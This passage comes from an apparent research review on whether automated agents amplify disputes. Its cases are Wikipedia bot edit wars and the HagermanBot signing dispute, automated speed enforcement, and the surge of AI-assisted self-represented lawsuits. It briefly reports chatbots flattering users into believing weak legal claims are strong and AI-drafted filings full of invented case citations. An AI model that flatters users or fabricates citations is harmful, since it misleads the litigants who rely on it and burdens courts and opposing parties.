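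The evidence is weaker for languages other than English. Of the 1,732 reverts identified as fights after filtering, 1,722 were on English Wikipedia, where both researchers had edited for more than ten years. Fights in other languages may have gone unrecognised. On Spanish Wikipedia, about 6 per cent of reverts might be conflict, and nearly all of these are unclassified or labelled "revert". Both researchers had also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, but they published their data and code so that others could check the result.

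Tsvetkova and Yasseri, who co-wrote the original study, have since moved close to the replication's conclusions. Their 2024 review with colleagues, *Human-machine social systems* (published in a journal as *A new sociology of humans and machines*), says that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict". It describes these reverts as routine maintenance or as reflections of conflicts between the bots' human owners, but does not estimate how many fall into each group.

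The earlier reading still appears in other work. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024), a handbook chapter drafted later that year, attributes these reverts mainly to bots' differing guidelines and instructions, and does not cite the replication. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) again uses Wikipedia's bots to illustrate how software agents may develop "persistent conflicts". Some of the bots did, as the next cases show, but the half-million routine reverts are poor evidence of such conflicts.

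### Fights with and without a quarrel

In most of the real fights that Geiger and Halfaker describe, the bots' developers had agreed all along. For example, Mathbot maintained 54 index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics. A Wikipedia link can have its own display text, and Mathbot always included it, even when it merely repeated the article's name. FrescoBot deleted these repetitions every month or two, and Mathbot restored them in its next daily update.

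The fight lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and came to 41 reverts. The displayed links were the same either way, so it is hard to see whom it harmed. A developer fixed the problem once somebody raised it on a talk page. Nobody had checked earlier because, as with the unattended edit war on the gardening wiki, the fight had caused too little trouble.

AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II had a much faster fight in July 2016. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. They made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. When several editors complained, Cyberbot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and explained what had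 gone wrong. The bots damaged articles, but there was no human disagreement for them to amplify.

People can also start such a fight by forgetting something. In August 2009 editors decided to rename the category for Super NES games to use the console's full name. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to remove an old instruction that sent everything in the new category back to the old one. Cydebot followed the new instruction and RussBot followed the old one, until RussBot's developer noticed and removed the old instruction.

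In Mathbot's other fight, the people behind the bots did disagree. Mathbot's index pages linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the possible meanings of an ambiguous title. Mathematics editors found these links useful for coordinating their work, but Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged them. Several bots run by members of a disambiguation project replaced them with direct links, and Mathbot restored the originals at its next update.

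A member of the disambiguation project noticed and wrote to Mathbot's developer, who insisted that the index was useful and asked the other bots to make an exception. The other side replied that working lists did not belong among the encyclopedia's articles. The argument moved to the mathematics project's talk page and then to a separate discussion with a straw poll, where dozens of people took part and some began to get personal. After two months and 17,500 words, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists, with the disputed links, on the mathematics project's pages.

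This is the clearest case of bots fighting out a disagreement between people, though the bots handled only the first part of it. Their reverts brought the disagreement to light, but delegation may also have delayed the argument, because somebody maintaining the lists by hand would probably have noticed much sooner that another editor kept changing them. People wrote the 17,500 words that followed, which a count of reverts doesn't include.

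Wikipedia's editors had already spotted and resolved every real conflict between bots that Geiger and Halfaker found. This is reassuring, but conflicts nobody had discussed would also have been the hardest for the researchers to recognise.

### Permission to run

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, Ruth would need approval for each of her metric bot's tasks from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers that has existed in some form since 2004. She would have to describe exactly what the bot will do and show that the task is harmless, useful and backed by consensus. Other editors can comment, and the group usually allows a short, monitored trial first. Even an approved bot should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute, and fewer if the task isn't urgent, so that people can review its edits.

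Ruth's request would fail for lack of consensus, since Desmond could object before the bot edited any pages. If she ran the bot anyway, any administrator could block it immediately.

An editor who dislikes what an approved bot is doing can write to its operator, who has to respond. Many bots also have a stop button on their user page. If neither works, administrators can block the bot, and the group that approves bots can formally re-examine it and withdraw its approval or add new conditions. The group has authority only over bots, so operators who behave badly towards each other go through the same dispute resolution as other editors.

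Reviewers approve bot tasks one at a time, which may explain why they let the link-syntax fight through. Neither Mathbot's lists nor FrescoBot's tidying would have alarmed a reviewer who considered them separately. The policy, as it stood in 2024, addresses such loops separately from approval. Bots generally should not make edits that are only cosmetic, and anyone who sees one is supposed to report it to the operator instead of undoing it, because the reversal would also be a cosmetic edit.

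Geiger and Halfaker take the rarity of real fights as evidence that this system works. If it does, that is a reason not to expect fights to be as rare among bots that need no approval, such as pricing bots. A study of Wikipedia's bots will find few open disputes if the approval process has already turned away most bots whose tasks people openly dispute. Tsvetkova and colleagues likewise warned that Wikipedia's bots are screened and monitored in a way that many others on the internet are not.

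### Disputes that leave no revert

Even on Wikipedia, both studies would miss some disputes, because they count a revert only when a whole page returns exactly to an earlier text. Suppose Ruth's bot puts the centimetres first at midnight, Oona corrects a spelling mistake at six, and Desmond's bot puts the inches first at noon. No earlier version had both the inches first and the corrected spelling, so the page's hash matches none of them and neither study counts a revert. If somebody makes a new correction between every two swaps, the bots can undo each other's edits for a year without a single counted revert. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that a method that also detected partial reverts might find a different share of conflict.

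A larger gap is that both studies' findings about bot fights cover only bots reverting other bots, while people make many of the reverts themselves. According to Yasseri, people revert up to 8 per cent of bots' edits in some language editions, and other bots revert about 2 per cent. Some of those people object to the bot's task, or to having a bot enforce the rule at all. Geiger and Halfaker found many such disputes that involved no reverts between bots, and left them for later research.

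Newer data fills part of this gap. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, which Newcomb and Mangane wrote as students on a research programme in 2021, examined four busy bots on English Wikipedia during three weeks of January 2019, including their interactions with people. They found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. One bot, RonBot, had put many football players in a category for players with no stated position, although most of their pages gave one. People undid hundreds of its edits, and its operator repaired the rest over the following days.

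People also reverted many of AnomieBOT's edits, though there was mostly nothing wrong with them. In 93 per cent of these cases in articles, the person undid somebody else's edit at the same time. Typically, one editor added a badly written passage, AnomieBOT tidied its references, and a second editor removed the whole passage. The dispute was between the two editors, and the bot's edit supported neither side.

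The study did find one small contest between people and a bot. Several editors tried to change a page that Cyberbot I maintained, and each time the bot restored its own version. The contest ended after six edits, when somebody moved the page out of the bot's way. A bot can therefore hold a position until people find a way round it, though this dispute was too small to call an edit war. The study also counted only reverts made within 24 hours. Most of the reverts that Geiger and Halfaker collected came much later, so the study's failure to find fights between bots is weak evidence that there were none.

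All these bots were fairly simple scripts that followed their developers' instructions. Wikipedia has since seen a different kind of agent, based on language models. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that in March 2026 editors barred articles from containing text generated by such models. It also mentions a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist.

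Neither of the two main studies compared disputes with and without bots, so neither measured amplification directly. Geiger and Halfaker showed that most of the supposed fights were not fights, but bots could still have prolonged a real disagreement. Yasseri cites a study by Vedres and colleagues that comes closer to the right comparison. It found that pairs of human editors collaborated less after one of them began to run a bot. This doesn't show whether they also quarrelled more, since people can stop working together without falling out.

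## What happens when a loosely applied rule is enforced every time?

An agent can start a dispute even if nobody runs another agent against it. Suppose the gardening wiki's style page had always included a rule to put metric units first, and Ruth had applied it by hand to a page or two a month. Desmond might never have noticed, or might have thought the rule was a suggestion. If Ruth then ran a script that applied the rule to all 400 pages overnight, he would learn the next morning that somebody was serious about enforcing it.

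The sociologist Bruno Latour made a similar point about speeding cars. A neighbourhood can slow them with police officers or speed bumps, but an officer can wave an ambulance through, while a speed bump jolts it as hard as it jolts a reckless driver. In "The Lives of Bots", a chapter of the Institute of Network Cultures' *Critical Point of View* (2011), Stuart Geiger argues that Wikipedia's bots are closer to speed bumps than to tools like an officer's radar gun. Giving a task to a machine can change the task, even when the written rule stays the same.

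Latour also thought that speed bumps are less final than they look. Engineers and officials decided to install them, and residents may find it easier to persuade the public works department than the police. Geiger's main example, a bot that signed people's comments, fits both parts of the comparison.

### Signing other people's comments

Wikipedia's editors discuss articles on talk pages, which work like any other page, so a comment carries no name unless its author adds one. Readers can find the author in the page's history, but this is tedious. Under the site's Signatures guideline, editors were therefore supposed to sign every comment, usually by typing four tildes, which the software turns into a name and a time. Nobody was supposed to be punished for failing to sign.

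Volunteers filled in some of the missing signatures by hand. On 17 October 2006, an editor called ZeroOne added a note naming the author of a comment posted 25 minutes earlier. He did the same for another comment two minutes after that, and spent twenty minutes on eight more later that morning. Other unsigned comments went days or weeks without a note, and many never got one. ZeroOne suggested that a bot could do the work, but the discussion stopped after about a dozen comments.

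Another editor, Hagerman, wrote such a bot anyway and applied to the Bot Approvals Group on 1 December. One member asked for a proof of concept and a technical detail, then approved the bot about 24 hours later. No other editor took part. HagermanBot started just after midnight on 3 December and signed 790 comments on its first day. At ZeroOne's pace of eight in twenty minutes, signing that many by hand would have taken nearly 33 hours.

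Editors began objecting within days. Some complained that the bot signed their comments before they could do it themselves, which made them look as if they had broken the rule. Others did not want a bot editing messages on their own talk pages. A few refused to sign at all, or had their own way of signing. An editor called Sensemaker typed "-Sensemaker" after each comment, which the bot did not recognise, so it added a note that Sensemaker usually deleted. This happened about a dozen times in the first few days. Other editors had nothing against signatures but disliked a bot imposing them on everyone, and one wanted it to sign only for people who had asked.

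Sensemaker asked Hagerman how to make HagermanBot stop. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to exempt him, and changed the code a quarter of an hour later. Then a supporter of the bot pointed out that Sensemaker's signature did not include the time, which other people needed to follow a discussion, and Hagerman changed the code back. Sensemaker protested in a comment that he forgot or declined to sign, and HagermanBot signed it for him.

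Sensemaker took the matter to the approvals group, where the two sides argued over which of them needed to win agreement. The critics said that fixing an occasional missing signature was fundamentally different from fixing all of them at once, so Hagerman needed consensus for the bot. His supporters replied that the guideline already had consensus, and that anyone who disliked the result should get the guideline changed. Both sides could accept that signatures were useful. Sensemaker acknowledged that the bot might be convenient for others, but asked to be left alone as a courtesy. In the terms used for contested norms, he was disputing the rule's authority over him more than its content.

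On 6 December, an editor named Rich Farmbrough proposed a list of people whose comments the bot would skip. He thought Hagerman had read the guideline correctly, but he wanted bots to be "better behaved than people" so that editors would not turn against bots in general. Hagerman agreed the next day, four days after the bot's first edit. Complaints were still coming in a month later, but Hagerman could now answer them by pointing to the list. He and Farmbrough then helped design a more general version, a tag that keeps compliant bots off a page. The approvals group eventually required many new bots to support the tag or something similar.

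Geiger concludes that the bot exposed two groups of editors who had been reading a vague guideline differently without anybody noticing. While enforcement was patchy, one group could believe that signing was required and the other that it was optional, and each saw enough on the talk pages to support its belief. This counts as amplification, because the bot produced reverts and arguments where there had been almost none. The disagreement seems to have done little harm. Some people were irritated for a few days, and Wikipedia got a convention about bots that it probably needed.

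The opt-out also ended the dispute with unusually little disruption. One person's unsigned comments caused little trouble for everyone else, so the bot could skip that person and still do nearly all of its job. A city cannot exempt drivers who dislike the speed limit in the same way, because their speeding would endanger other people.

This research on how editors respond to bots that police them covers the history of only one bot. Most of the people who wrote to Hagerman reported bugs or thanked him, while a small but growing minority complained. People who write to a bot's operator are not a random sample of editors, so the case is better evidence of the kinds of objections people have than of how common those objections are.

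### Taking the links off dates

HagermanBot uncovered a disagreement that few people knew they had. In Wikipedia's dispute over linked dates, editors were already arguing when the agents arrived.

Dates in many articles used to be in double square brackets, which turned "27 May" and "2007" into links to pages about that day and that year. The brackets also let the software show dates in each logged-in reader's preferred order. Some editors wanted to keep this. Others thought that a biography did not need a link to a list of events on 27 May. In 2008 the Manual of Style was changed to discourage the practice, and editors who agreed with the change began using scripts and a bot to remove the links en masse. Their opponents denied that the community had ever agreed to this.

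In January 2009, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee opened a case on the dispute and banned large-scale linking or delinking of dates until the case ended, according to The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. The final decision, in June, imposed remedies on 21 editors by The Signpost's count, ranging from admonitions to bans from the whole site. It also halted mass delinking until the committee heard of a process that the community had approved, and required any delinking bot to work in a manner approved by the Bot Approvals Group. Because the case was about the editors' behaviour, the community still had to decide what to do with the links.

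Editors had already proposed such a process, and the page for Wikipedia's *Full-date unlinking bot* records what they did next:

| Date in 2009 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Editors first propose the bot |
| 22 June | A request for comment opens |
| 8 July | The community approves the plan |
| 9 August | Editors settle the list of exceptions |
| 23 August | The bot's code goes up for public scrutiny |
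| 12 September | The approvals group allows a trial |
| 2 October to 5 November | The bot makes 51, then 202, then 505 trial edits |
| 7 November | Full operation begins |
| 30 December | The bot finishes |

The proposal, discussion and testing took more than five months, and the job took less than eight weeks. According to The Signpost, an arbitrator proposed in October that the committee formally recognise this bot as the process it had asked for.

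The bot's rules were cautious. It removed links only from full dates with a day, month and year, and from partial dates joined to them in a range. It left links to standalone years and skipped articles about years or months. It obeyed the keep-off tag that came out of the HagermanBot affair. It edited each page only once, even if somebody undid its edit. An editor who cared about the links in one article could therefore restore them with a single edit, and the bot could not take part in an edit war.

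The earlier scripts and bot probably added mainly speed to the dispute. They didn't start it, and the committee sanctioned people for their own behavior. With a script, one side could apply its reading of the style guide to a great many articles while the other side was still arguing about what the guide should say. Anyone who waited for the discussion to finish would have found most of the disputed articles already changed. The January injunction is consistent with this, because it stopped large-scale changes in both directions but did not stop the argument. However, nobody has compared the case with a similar dispute in which editors made the changes by hand, and Wikipedia's editors can fall out over punctuation without automation.

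In the end, a bot removed date links on a large scale, as the first group had wanted, with less conflict than before. This suggests that many objectors had minded the lack of agreement more than the automation. But the calm may have had other causes. The ruling had just sanctioned 21 people, which must have discouraged the rest, and the exceptions kept the bot away from some of the links that editors were most likely to defend.

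### One speed limit, 52 programs

HagermanBot's supporters thought they were only applying the guideline. That assumes the guideline determines how it should be applied. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, tested that assumption on the speed limit, which looks about as definite as a rule can be. The researchers recorded a car's speed on an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the same data on its speed and the limits along the road. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets.

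The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent, and gave the third a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

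Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets for this one drive ranged from zero to the number of sensor readings above the limit. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a car spends two minutes at 3 mph over the limit. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 120 tickets, one that treats the whole stretch as a single offence issues one, and one that ignores speeds less than 5 mph over the limit issues none. A police officer with a radar gun rarely has to choose between these approaches, because the gun gives one reading and the officer writes one ticket.

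Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Some of the speeding happened because hills pushed the car over the limit while its cruise control was set exactly to it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and she would accept it if she could build in an exception for herself.

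The students were writing tickets that nobody would have to pay, and a police force that bought such a system would presumably tell the supplier how to count. But someone at the police force or the supplier would still decide what the speed limit means in practice, and drivers who accept the limit may well object to that decision.

Adding a lawyer to a programming team may not stop its software from making a rule stricter. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which fifteen teams wrote software to tell people how part of the US bankruptcy code applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice. An agent that applies a rule every time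 may therefore be applying a harsher rule than the one people had agreed to or put up with.

Even a law translated perfectly into code could be too harsh, because lawmakers may have set the penalty expecting patchy enforcement. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that such laws carry an implicit assumption of leniency. Suppose the fine for speeding is 100 dollars and the police catch one speeding trip in 200. A driver who speeds on 200 trips a year pays about 100 dollars a year in fines. If cameras catch every trip, she pays 20,000 dollars.

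She will presumably slow down, and if she thinks the limit is sensible, she will do nothing more. But if she thinks it is absurdly low, she now has a reason to contest tickets and sign petitions, which she didn't have when speeding cost her 100 dollars a year. The city could keep her yearly bill the same by cutting the fine to 50 cents, but it has to think of this before switching the cameras on, and the revenue gives it a reason to keep the fine as it is.

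### The case for enforcing every time

The best argument for full enforcement is that leniency is rarely handed out evenly. In Florida a speeding ticket costs more from 10 mph over the limit, so officers often record 9 to give the driver a break. According to Mother Jones' *New Study Says Florida Traffic Cops Are Biased* (2017), 35 per cent of white drivers got this break, compared with 25 per cent of Black and Hispanic drivers. A machine that recorded the speed it measured would have given nobody the break. Hartzog and colleagues, who criticise automated enforcement, concede that it could reduce bias and abuse of discretion.

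However, cameras do not remove all unfairness, because even if they treat all passing cars alike, they may be placed in some neighbourhoods and not others. *Automated Stategraft* (Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers, 2024) describes American cities that use automated traffic enforcement to fill budget gaps, and argues that Black communities increasingly bear the brunt.

Automated enforcement can treat drivers equally without being strict. A program that let every driver go up to 9 mph over the limit would be as even-handed as one that allowed no speeding at all. Drivers would soon learn about the allowance and treat it as the real limit, but that limit would be the same for everyone. Leniency in unusual cases is harder to program. As Hartzog told Ars Technica, an automated system needs its exceptions specified in advance, so someone has to anticipate cases such as ambulances.

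A second argument for full enforcement is that it exposes bad rules. A bad rule can survive for decades if the few people caught breaking it pay the fine and everyone else ignores it. Digital Trends reports that Mats Järlström, an Oregon man, became curious about how traffic lights work after his household received a red-light ticket, which the family paid without disputing. He found that neither Oregon nor the federal government had a law on how long a yellow light must last, and that the formula engineers used dated from the late 1950s. Most people who pay a ticket do not go on to study traffic engineering, but the more tickets a city issues, the likelier it is that one of them goes to someone who will.

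People subject to a strictly enforced rule may also oppose the enforcement without challenging the rule itself. In Arlington, Texas, opponents of red-light cameras collected more than 11,000 signatures to put a ban on the ballot, and 59 per cent of voters supported it. The cameras were removed, but running a red light remained illegal. Objectors to HagermanBot similarly got their opt-out, and the guideline did not change.

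Exposure also requires somebody with time to hear the complaints. Hagerman could change his bot's behaviour in a quarter of an hour, but courts are slower. The National Academies warn that if most drivers do not accept a speed limit as legitimate, enforcing it will overwhelm police, prosecutors and courts with violations. Those officials learn that the rule is unpopular, if they did not already know, but have less time to do anything about it.

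As a compromise, Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and suggest that whoever automates one stage should deliberately keep people, or some other source of delay, in another. Wikipedia's 3RRBot, which Geiger mentions, worked this way. It looked for editors who had broken the three-revert rule and reported them to administrators, who could decide what to do. The drawback is that this brings back discretion, and with it the kind of favouritism that Florida's officers showed. That seems acceptable where violations are minor and circumstances vary a lot, but less so where the people with discretion have a record of using it badly.

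Software can also prevent violations rather than punish them. At the conference that Robohub covered, Hartzog called perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement. The distinction matters for AI agents designed to refuse to break the law for their principals. Legal scholars discuss such agents in Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which lists "perfect enforcement" among the risks. Prevention would spare people the fines, but it would also weaken the argument that enforcement exposes flawed rules. If the Järlströms' car had automatically stopped before the junction, they would have received no ticket, and Mats Järlström would have had little reason to look up how long the yellow light lasted.

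## Do automated filings multiply legal disputes?

Writing a legal complaint used to be hard enough to stop most people from suing without a lawyer. A chatbot can now draft one in minutes, but someone at the court still has to read it. The number of Americans who sue without a lawyer has risen steeply since chatbots became popular. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise chatbots caused and whether it is bad. Companies automated their claims long before this, so there is also a record of what happens when only one side has the software.

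### More suits, and more paper in each

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) provides the largest count, using records of more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts since 2005. It excludes prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as suits over product recalls. People represented themselves in about 11 per cent of the remaining cases until 2022, 14.5 per cent in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

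Almost all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, who brought an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Shah and Levy also counted how many docket entries each case collected in its first 180 days. A docket is the court's running list of motions, replies, orders and hearings in a case. They matched 46 million entries to their cases, drawing on 54 of the 94 federal districts. Those 54 districts handle about 80 per cent of self-represented cases.

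| Entries per case in the first 180 days | Before chatbots | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented, all types | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Self-represented, "simple" types | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Self-represented, "complex" types | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| With lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

Most news reports cited a larger figure. By the second quarter of 2025, the average court had 158 per cent more entries from self-represented cases than before chatbots. This figure already includes the growth in the number of cases, although 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* presents it as an additional burden. Cases rose by 87 per cent and entries per case by 38 per cent, and 1.87 × 1.38 is about 2.58, which is a rise of 158 per cent in total entries.

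The plaintiffs may not have written all the extra entries. A motion usually brings a reply from the other side and an order from the judge, so two extra motions could produce six extra entries. Cases with lawyers became busier too, and Shah and Levy suspect that lawyers use the same kind of software. They worry about an arms race in which each side files more because the other does, as in the contests where greater volume improves the odds, but they can't tell from their data who is responding to whom.

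Self-represented cases don't seem to be lasting longer so far. About the same share end within 180 days as before the pandemic. If chatbots are amplifying these disputes, they are doing it by adding actions, and the courts are handling the extra work without visible delay.

### Was it the chatbots?

Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at the same time, in November 2022, so there is no comparison group of litigants without it. Shah and Levy therefore argue only that the pattern is hard to explain without AI, and don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise.

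In 2025, all but six states had more self-represented cases than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Local causes, such as a court opening a good help desk, can't explain an increase this widespread, but national ones could.

The rise in self-representation also varied by type of case. Shah and Levy divided case types by how often people represented themselves before chatbots were available. The self-represented share rose sharply in the "simple" half, which includes civil rights and foreclosure, and barely moved in the "complex" half, which includes patents and product liability. This makes sense if chatbots mainly help people write complaints, since a patent suit takes much more than a complaint. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cause unrelated to AI could produce a similar pattern. If such a cause raised self-representation by half in every type of case, a type that started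 at 50 per cent would gain 25 points and one that started at 4 per cent would gain only 2. *The New Pro Se* offers stronger evidence. The self-represented share rose by only 0.14 points in intellectual property cases and fell by 2.3 points in Social Security cases, whereas a general rise would have lifted both.

The most direct evidence is the text of the complaints. Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1 per cent of those from 2023, 3.5 per cent from 2024, 10.5 per cent from 2025 and 18 per cent from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably has too few from people without lawyers, because it comes from an archive to which mainly lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute. The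 results show that AI drafting is spreading through the federal courts, but they can't show that AI caused anyone to sue, since a person who would have sued anyway may use a chatbot to save time.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes most of this. Its main alternative explanation is that people who fall behind on their debts get sued, can't afford lawyers, and represent themselves. Household debt reached 18.8 trillion dollars by the end of 2025. The paper adds that self-representation also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the current rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

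The self-represented share did rise before ChatGPT, but that rise only reversed the pandemic dip. In Shah and Levy's second database, which puts the share a few points higher throughout, it fell from 14.1 per cent in 2019 to 12.5 per cent by 2021, then returned to 14.1 per cent in 2022. By 2025 it was 19.9 per cent.

A bigger problem with the point about debt is that people sued by their creditors are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Financial hardship could also produce plaintiffs, such as people who have lost a job or a house. However, *The New Pro Se* found that the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent, which would be odd if poverty was driving the increase.

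Georgetown Law also suggests that politics played a part, because in 2025 the new administration cut back federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to bring their own suits. This may well have added to that year's figures, but the self-represented share had already risen by about three points in fiscal 2024, which ended before the administration took office. Politics will complicate later figures even more. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a senior magistrate judge expects the court's civil caseload to double this year because of both immigration detainees' petitions and AI-assisted suits.

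Its last technical objection is that AI detectors are unreliable. They can mistake the prose of non-native English speakers for AI, and they miss paraphrased AI text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* later found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

That is a good reason to doubt the 18 per cent figure, but a much weaker reason to doubt the trend. If Pangram often mistook ordinary legal prose for AI writing, it should have done so before 2023 too, yet it flagged only one complaint in 800 from that period. AI text that escapes detection because it was paraphrased would make the later figures too low.

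The Stanford team tried to measure the level of AI use accurately by starting with filings known to have been written with AI's help, because judges had caught them citing cases that don't exist. It then estimated how many other filings resembled these more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimate for 2026 was more than a third of the complaints examined. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco, and notes that it excludes debt-collection cases.

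Chatbots have very probably contributed to the rise in suits, but nobody can say how much. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that the important question is whether AI leads to litigation that would not otherwise have reached a court. No study has answered that question, in his view, and the designs used so far cannot.

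### Old grievances or new quarrels?

Suppose chatbots did bring in most of the new plaintiffs. Levy gave 404 Media a possible explanation. People are always getting hurt at work or mistreated in some other way, so the number of possible complaints stays fairly steady, and chatbots made it cheaper to take one to court. On this account, the extra plaintiffs are the people Felstiner and colleagues worried about. Their suits count as amplification, but it would be strange to call a valid claim harmful merely because the plaintiff could not previously afford to bring it.

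The clearest example is the federal court in Vermont, which received about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the additional cases came from immigrants who wanted a judge to order the immigration service to decide their applications, some of which had been pending for two years or more. Online groups shared instructions, and one Reddit user described getting a first draft from Microsoft's Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. The immigrants had a grievance about the delays with or without a chatbot.

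Even here, AI accounts for only part of the benefit, since the applicants also learned from each other that Vermont had a fast docket and would hear their cases. And if officials prioritize the applications of people who sue, everyone else may wait longer.

Chatbots can also create disputes, or at least encourage them. *The New Pro Se* suggests that they tend to agree with their users, so a person with a weak claim comes to think it is strong. A lawyer might have told the same person to drop it, and the work of drafting would have deterred others. If many of the new suits are of this kind, new suits should fail more often than earlier ones.

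Shah and Levy found little sign of this in the cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60 per cent of self-represented cases before chatbots and 63 per cent afterwards. Settlements went from 20 to 23 per cent, losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent. *The New Pro Se* compared complaints with and without signs of AI drafting, and the AI-flagged ones did somewhat worse. They had more legal citations, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, against 53.6 per cent of the rest, and they more often ended before the defendant had even answered. (They also had a lower win rate, but that rests on three wins in 47 judgments and means very little.)

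These results conflict less than they seem to. Flagged complaints made up about 18 per cent of the finished cases in that comparison. If judges dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only 1.3 points, which would be hard to notice in Shah and Levy's totals. Both studies are also limited because many of the newest cases are still open and may end differently from those that finished quickly.

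At a constant success rate, twice as many cases means twice as many successes. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these will be nuisance payments from defendants who would rather pay than keep litigating, but it seems unlikely that all of them are. The new plaintiffs also don't appear to be habitual litigants. In *The New Pro Se*, 79 per cent of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 per cent of the other complaints.

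Law360 describes a man who fits Levy's account well. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before he and his son used AI to sue four universities for racial discrimination in admissions. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. But in another case Law360 reports, a woman filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help, and the court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. The opposing side's lawyer thinks she would have recovered something if she had hired a lawyer, so being able to write more seems to have lost her a valid claim.

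Georgetown Law's most heated objection is that Shah and Levy, by calling these cases a burden, blame people for using the only legal help they can afford. The objection has a point, because courts exist to hear claims, and filings by people with lawyers have risen too. But judges have no more hours in the day than before, and Congress, which sets the number of federal judgeships, has added few since 1990. Other litigants wait while judges read the filings, and defendants pay to answer them. Lee (2026) reports in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* that companies that manage mortgages now face suits full of invented citations and arguments that courts rejected long ago. Defendants' lawyers have to look up each invented case to confirm that it doesn't exist.

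The additional suits seem to come largely from people pursuing claims they already had. But the increase in paperwork per suit looks more like escalation, since the cases settle only slightly more often, end no sooner and take more reading.

### When only the company has the software

State and local courts handle more than 90 per cent of American civil cases. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that new civil cases in these courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Contract disputes drove the increase, and the National Center for State Courts does not know whether AI contributed. But contract disputes include debt collection, where the party with the software is usually the plaintiff.

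Companies that buy unpaid debts were using templates and spreadsheets to file suits in bulk long before chatbots. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) estimated that debt suits rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Fewer than 10 per cent of defendants had lawyers. In places with data, more than 70 per cent of cases ended in a default judgment, in which the court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded.

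When a defendant doesn't answer a complaint and the court enters a default judgment, the case ends quickly and leaves a very short docket. The models predict this kind of lopsided contest when one side has an agent and the other doesn't. Measuring amplification by the number of actions misses nearly everything wrong with such a case. The company may have sued the wrong person or asked for the wrong amount, and nobody is likely to notice if the defendant doesn't respond.

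Checking these cases by hand does not work well. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* describes a tool that David Engstrom's team is building with the Los Angeles Superior Court to look for legal errors before a default judgment is entered. The tool could catch as many as 10 per cent of problematic judgments, which would be a major improvement. The public funds the court's review, but defendants bear the consequences of any errors it misses. If chatbots led more defendants to respond, debt suits would become longer and more numerous by every measure of activity, and the results would probably be fairer.

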